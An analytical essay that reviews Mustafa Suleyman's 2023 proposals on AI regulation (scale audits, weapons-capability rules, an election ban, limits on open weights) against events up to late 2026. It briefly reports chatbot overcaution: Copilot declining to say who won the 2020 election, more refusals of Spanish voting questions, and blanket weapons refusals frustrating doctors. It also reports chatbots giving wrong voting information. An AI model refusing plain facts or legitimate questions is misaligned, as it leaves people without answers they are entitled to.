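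Suleyman had most trouble answering the objection that nobody could enforce a restriction. He had accepted the comparison of enforcement to catching rain in one's hands, and a short gap between open and closed models makes that comparison more apt. If one country forbids the release of dangerous weights, a developer in another can still publish them, and a single release is enough to defeat the ban. Mallaby proposes an agreement between the United States and China, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He would loosen American chip controls a little to get it, whereas Suleyman wanted to use chips as a choke point.

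Both governments have reason to fear criminals and terrorists who have such models, so an agreement is at least conceivable. Mallaby thinks regulators could enforce rules on AI because training takes huge, visible clusters of chips, though more efficient training makes such enforcement less reliable.

### Microsoft's position in 2026

On 24 July 2026 Microsoft publicly sided with open weights by signing the letter. The letter had 25 signatories at first, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI had joined by the time Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32. Microsoft later put the number at more than 270. Google had signed by August, but Anthropic had not.

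Six days after the letter came out, Nikkei Asia published an interview with Suleyman. Asked whether Microsoft could offer businesses an alternative to Chinese open-weight models, he said it was possible and the company was thinking about it, according to 观察者网's *真慕了，微软高管琢磨：要不我们也学中国开放吧？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Microsoft might release some of its in-house MAI models as open weights. It had kept them closed until then, but had published versions of an older family, Phi. Suleyman called the company very pragmatic and said its main job was to give customers the best performance.

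This does not contradict what he said in 2023. He had always made an exception for models below the danger level, and he was now talking about releasing only some models. 杨 reports in *AI战略或将转向，报道：中国AI崛起下，微软考虑支持“开放权重”AI模型* that Suleyman said in the same interview that precaution would soon matter more than ever and that developers first had to show they could deliver safe models. He also wanted the industry to agree on safeguards before it deployed more capable models.

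The letter is harder to reconcile with his old position. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". In 2023 Suleyman had agreed with Wiblin that restrictions should come early, in anticipation of harm. Nobody can recall released weights, so waiting for a demonstrated harm may mean acting too late. Suleyman need not have agreed with every line his employer signed, but the reasons he reportedly gave for considering a release were commercial, and the accounts of the interview mention no test that a model would have to pass first.

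The whole campaign has commercial motives. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* describes the letter as a way to promote Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where customers run AI models.

Critics of open models also have products to sell. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said in October that open models carry more risk "by definition". *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition* (Constantin, 2026) reports this alongside the narrower view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written in July that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Amodei's position is close to Suleyman's in 2023, and it is easier to defend than Princen's because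 letting people download a weak model does not make it a serious threat.

Constantin does cite evidence for Princen's concern. SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation, while Anthropic's Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish evaluating it. These refusal rates don't show how much GLM-5.2 would add for someone who already had the web, which is Suleyman's test.

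In November Microsoft announced MAI Licensed Weights, a scheme between open and closed release. A customer can adapt one of Microsoft's frontier models and run it in its own Azure account, but Microsoft does not publish the weights (Maldonado, 2026, *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*). The licence allows customers to run the models only in Azure (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). These are not open-weight models by the usual definition, because the public cannot download them.

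The arrangement addresses Suleyman's first premise, since Microsoft can presumably still cut off a customer who misuses a model. But it lacks one of the main benefits that Microsoft and the other signatories claimed for open weights in July, that customers would not be locked into a single provider.

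## Which rules Suleyman wanted, and whose interests they serve

By 2023 Suleyman had stopped expecting AI companies to restrain themselves. He had spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to get Google to accept outside oversight, and he told Wiblin that the effort failed because "naturally, power doesn't want that."

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made the sale conditional on an ethics and safety board with some independent members. Suleyman said on Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense, that they also ruled out military uses and state surveillance. Google never said publicly who sat on the board.

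Google announced its outside council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019 and abolished it on 4 April. Its members could not investigate beyond their brief, and would have seen only what the company chose to show them. Suleyman blamed campaigners on Twitter and at universities for its end, but more than 2,000 Google employees had also signed a petition against one of its members, Kay Coles James. Wiblin pointed out that any laboratory that gives the wider public a say will have to give influence to people whose views offend its staff. Suleyman agreed, and said people had to learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with.

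The "global interest company" would have given DeepMind much more independence. Suleyman planned a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders. It would have had a safety mission in its charter and been free to spend much of its income on scientific and social causes. Google's parent company had an obvious reason to refuse even without the council's collapse, since it would have given up control of one of the world's best AI laboratories.

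These bodies might have failed even with more power. OpenAI's board was much stronger, with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, less than three months after the interview. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board's legal power was not enough when the employees and the main investor wanted a different outcome.

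### The White House commitments

Inflection had already accepted looser restraints in July 2023, when it signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and let third parties report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

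The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. Inflection never built such a model while Suleyman ran it, so signing placed little burden on the company.

Wiblin asked which commitments should become law for all major laboratories in the United States and Britain. Suleyman said some should, and named three duties: scale audits, a framework for dangerous capabilities, and a ban on using models for electioneering. Only the rule on dangerous capabilities closely matches the White House text, under which companies were to test whether their models made weapons easier to develop. The text included no request to disclose a model's size and nothing specific about elections.

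### Scale audits

Suleyman reduced a scale audit to one question: "What size is your latest model?" He didn't say whether size meant parameters or training compute. But he had just disclosed Inflection's chip numbers, and he wanted Google DeepMind to declare how many FLOP it was using to train Gemini, its next model, which suggests he meant compute. Compute is the better measure because a developer can train a small model for a very long time, and a parameter count wouldn't show that.

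An auditor could check the answer against chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. A developer could still understate the figure by counting only the final training run, or by leaving out the larger model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one. The figure also has no effect unless somebody decides what happens when a model passes a given size.

The United States briefly had such a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

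The European Union's AI Act now comes closest to Suleyman's proposal. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to record each model's parameter count and training compute, and to give regulators the figures on request. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model exceeds that threshold, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Suleyman had wanted the figures made public, but the Act does not do this.

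California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

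California's threshold may already be too high. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a law that identifies the most capable models by compute could miss some of them. Europe's lower threshold will catch more of them, but it will also cover a growing number of models that are far from the frontier.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. By July 2026 his administration was considering an independent regulator to review the safety of leading models, Yang reported.

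### Coaching in weapons

Suleyman's framework for dangerous capabilities would cover help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with bombs in general. He said these were "pretty easy to document". They are easy to list, but it is much harder to decide when a model has given too much help. He wanted it to be impossible for a model to lower the barriers for people without specialist knowledge, which, taken literally, would also forbid a model that teaches chemistry well.

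A workable law would require measuring how much a model helps a novice and setting a limit. Governments would have to do some of the testing, because judging an answer about nuclear weapons can require classified knowledge. Even a careful test could miss a user who divides a project into dozens of innocent-looking questions. If developers made their models refuse any question close to the subject, they would also frustrate doctors and biologists.

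SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with such weapons. The law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources, which resembles Suleyman's test of what a model adds to the open web. But developers set their own limits, and California can penalise them for breaking the frameworks they publish but not simply for publishing weak ones.

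Europe is stricter. Developers of models with systemic risk must test for dangers and reduce them, and the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, have it withdrawn from the European market. Neither jurisdiction has adopted the outright ban that Suleyman asked for, and they were probably right not to, because it would cover so much ordinary science.

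### Who should do the checking

Both rules need an auditor who can see company secrets. Suleyman had talked with people at Stanford and elsewhere about giving university researchers access to models, and he supported the idea. But he worried that a doctoral student who learned a lab's secrets might soon take a job with a competitor.

He preferred penetration testers, consultants companies hire to break into their computer systems. He had discussed this with Jen Easterly, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency. These firms have long held security clearances, he said, and would lose business if they leaked. They could still say publicly whether a company met a standard.

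This is a good argument about secrecy but a weaker one about independence. A firm that depends on repeat business from a few laboratories has a reason to avoid upsetting them, and the same incentive led credit-rating agencies to approve bad mortgage securities before 2008. Consultants also change jobs, as academics do. Someone skilled at breaking into networks may not know whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct.

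In November 2026 OpenAI chose four specialist AI organisations, rather than universities or traditional security consultants, to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could address Suleyman's worry about auditors joining a rival. According to Herrera, Amodei had promised in September to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. These arrangements go much further than Google's council did, but the companies adopted them voluntarily and, without a law, could presumably end them.

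Suleyman also wanted companies to share information about weaknesses in their models. Security researchers often report a flaw to a software company privately so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, and Suleyman suggested a similar arrangement with about 60 days of confidentiality. He left this out of the legal duties he proposed because it was "a bit complicated", and hoped for a culture of sharing instead. Sharing could help because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But developers may not know how to fix a model's weakness within 60 days, and any fix would come too late for open weights that people have already downloaded.

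### Chatbots and elections

Suleyman's third rule was the broadest. He said AI models "just shouldn't be part of the political process", and that nobody should be able to ask Pi how it would vote or how two candidates differ. He accepted that voters would lose some useful information. Wiblin suggested that developers could restore some uses once they knew how to do so safely, and Suleyman called that the best approach.

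The proposal combined three activities that deserve different treatment: recommending a candidate, explaining the candidates' positions, and writing campaign material. Anyone can check whether a chatbot does the first two by asking it. Campaign material is much harder to police because a finished leaflet may not show who or what wrote it.

Suleyman knew that people would use open models for campaigning regardless. By the end of his answer he was asking only that large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google forbid this use in their terms of service, which would make it harder and "maybe even a little bit more taboo". Wiblin had asked what should be law, but this was another voluntary commitment. Wiblin cited Twitter's past ban on election advertising as an encouraging precedent. Three days before the episode came out, the company, by then called X, had announced that it would accept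 American political advertisements again.

The taboo did not take hold, and American campaigns were using deepfakes of their opponents by August 2026, CyberScoop reported. Many states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated election material, but a federal judge struck down one of California's in 2025 on free-speech grounds. A law against comparing two candidates would be even harder to defend in court. The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but the duties for such systems do not apply yet.

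Chatbots did give voters a lot of bad information before the 2026 midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions that people commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

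McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also tried five chatbots itself and got four to list candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a larger test in which the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

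These results support Suleyman's worry, but a ban is a poor remedy for most of them. Explaining how to register is not electioneering, and the large gap between ChatGPT and Claude suggests that better engineering could prevent many of the errors. Refusals also have drawbacks. In Gardner's data, 32 per cent of questions about voting asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

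Voters also need an alternative to chatbots. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people will not spend hours researching candidates at a county office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot a year earlier, but that chatbots were becoming more accurate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. A ban on recommending candidates would avoid most of these drawbacks and still stop a few companies from steering millions of votes.

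Suleyman was not in charge of Copilot when it gave the wrong answers. He had run Microsoft's consumer AI business after joining in 2024, but Jacob Andreou was leading Copilot by June 2026, according to *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026). In October, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) listed Andreou and Charles Lamanna as the executives in charge of Copilot, while Suleyman was developing models.

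In June 2024, when Suleyman was responsible for Copilot, *Wired* found that the chatbot would not say who had won the 2020 presidential election. This was close to the policy he had described to Wiblin, and it shows how a rule against political talk can stop a chatbot from stating a plain fact.

### Who gains from regulation

Many people in the industry suspected that calls for regulation were self-interested. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the established firms they are supposed to restrain. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said the same month that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. The charge also fits Suleyman's position well, though neither man was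 talking about him in particular.

Regulation can favour established companies even if nobody is lying about their reasons for supporting it. If complying with a law cost every developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.2 per cent of the billion dollars Inflection had raised, but 20 per cent of the money of a start-up with $10 million. Open developers also lose control of their models after release, so a law that holds developers responsible for everything their users do could end open release even without banning it. Established companies also help to write the rules, because governments invite them to the meetings, as the White House had invited Inflection.

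Suleyman called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but said he still believed he was right and hoped that other people would make the argument. Wiblin replied that he did not run an AI company and agreed with Suleyman.

That is a fair answer to the claim that only people who stand to profit want restrictions. The critics had interests too, since LeCun's employer was giving away its models and Ng invested in AI start-ups. But Wiblin's agreement doesn't show how a particular rule would affect competition, because a disinterested person can sincerely support a law that happens to protect the largest firms.

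Scale audits would favour established companies least. Every developer already knows roughly how much compute it used, so reporting the figure takes little work, and the companies with the most valuable secrets have the most to lose by reporting it. A revenue threshold like California's also spares small firms, and Inflection would almost certainly have fallen below it.

The election ban would not help them much either. It would restrict the large providers but not open models. But it would have hurt Inflection less than Google, because Pi was a companion and Google's business is answering questions.

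The weapons framework carries a serious risk of capture. Testing is expensive, and open developers might be unable to meet a requirement that safeguards keep working after release. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by paying for the tests and applying the rule only to models with dangerous abilities. If an open model with those abilities still can't meet the standard, the rule will favour closed companies, but keeping the model from terrorists may justify that. The anger Suleyman described was mostly about his wish to limit open release. That limit was not one of his three duties, and it would have helped companies like his far more than the duties would.

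### What he asks for now

When Suleyman called for common safeguards in July 2026, he also backed Demis Hassabis's proposal for industry self-regulation in the United States, according to 杨. In September he told Herrera that laboratories should disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", but would not say whether Microsoft was joining a safety pact that other companies were discussing.

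He now wants companies to disclose more than he did in 2023, when his first demand was only for a model's size, which is much less useful to know than what the model can do. But he is asking for less compulsion. He had told Wiblin that regulation was "the way that this is going to really change", whereas his newer proposals rely on companies to act first. Relying on companies is hard to reconcile with his experience at Google, and it makes regulatory capture more likely because the largest firms would write the rules themselves.

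Self-regulation can work when the law backs it. American stockbrokers answer to an industry body called FINRA, but federal law requires most of them to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA. AI companies may need the government's help even to begin regulating themselves. Herrera notes that executives have said a coordinated slowdown would need official consent to avoid breaking antitrust law, and that Trump has dismissed the warnings behind it as exaggerated. With no federal law expected soon, an industry agreement may be the most Suleyman can get for now, but he could ask for a law as well.

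He has at least begun to disclose something himself. In November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models' pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. If N is the number of tokens in a text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

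Suleyman endorsed OpenAI's transparency proposal the next day and promised to share Microsoft's progress in pretraining. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with permission, and published a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to IT之家's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). A lower score means better predictions.

This is a better guide to ability than size, because it reflects improvements in training methods as well as added compute. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln p of 1,200 each. If the first model's developer splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the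 second's splits it into 1,800, the models score 0.80 and 0.67. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so only the second model would seem to have passed that point, though the two are equally good.

Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to keep the test passages out of their training data, since a model that has memorised a text predicts it very well. An outsider could confirm that only by inspecting the training data, and Suleyman's promise to share scores does not include access to it.
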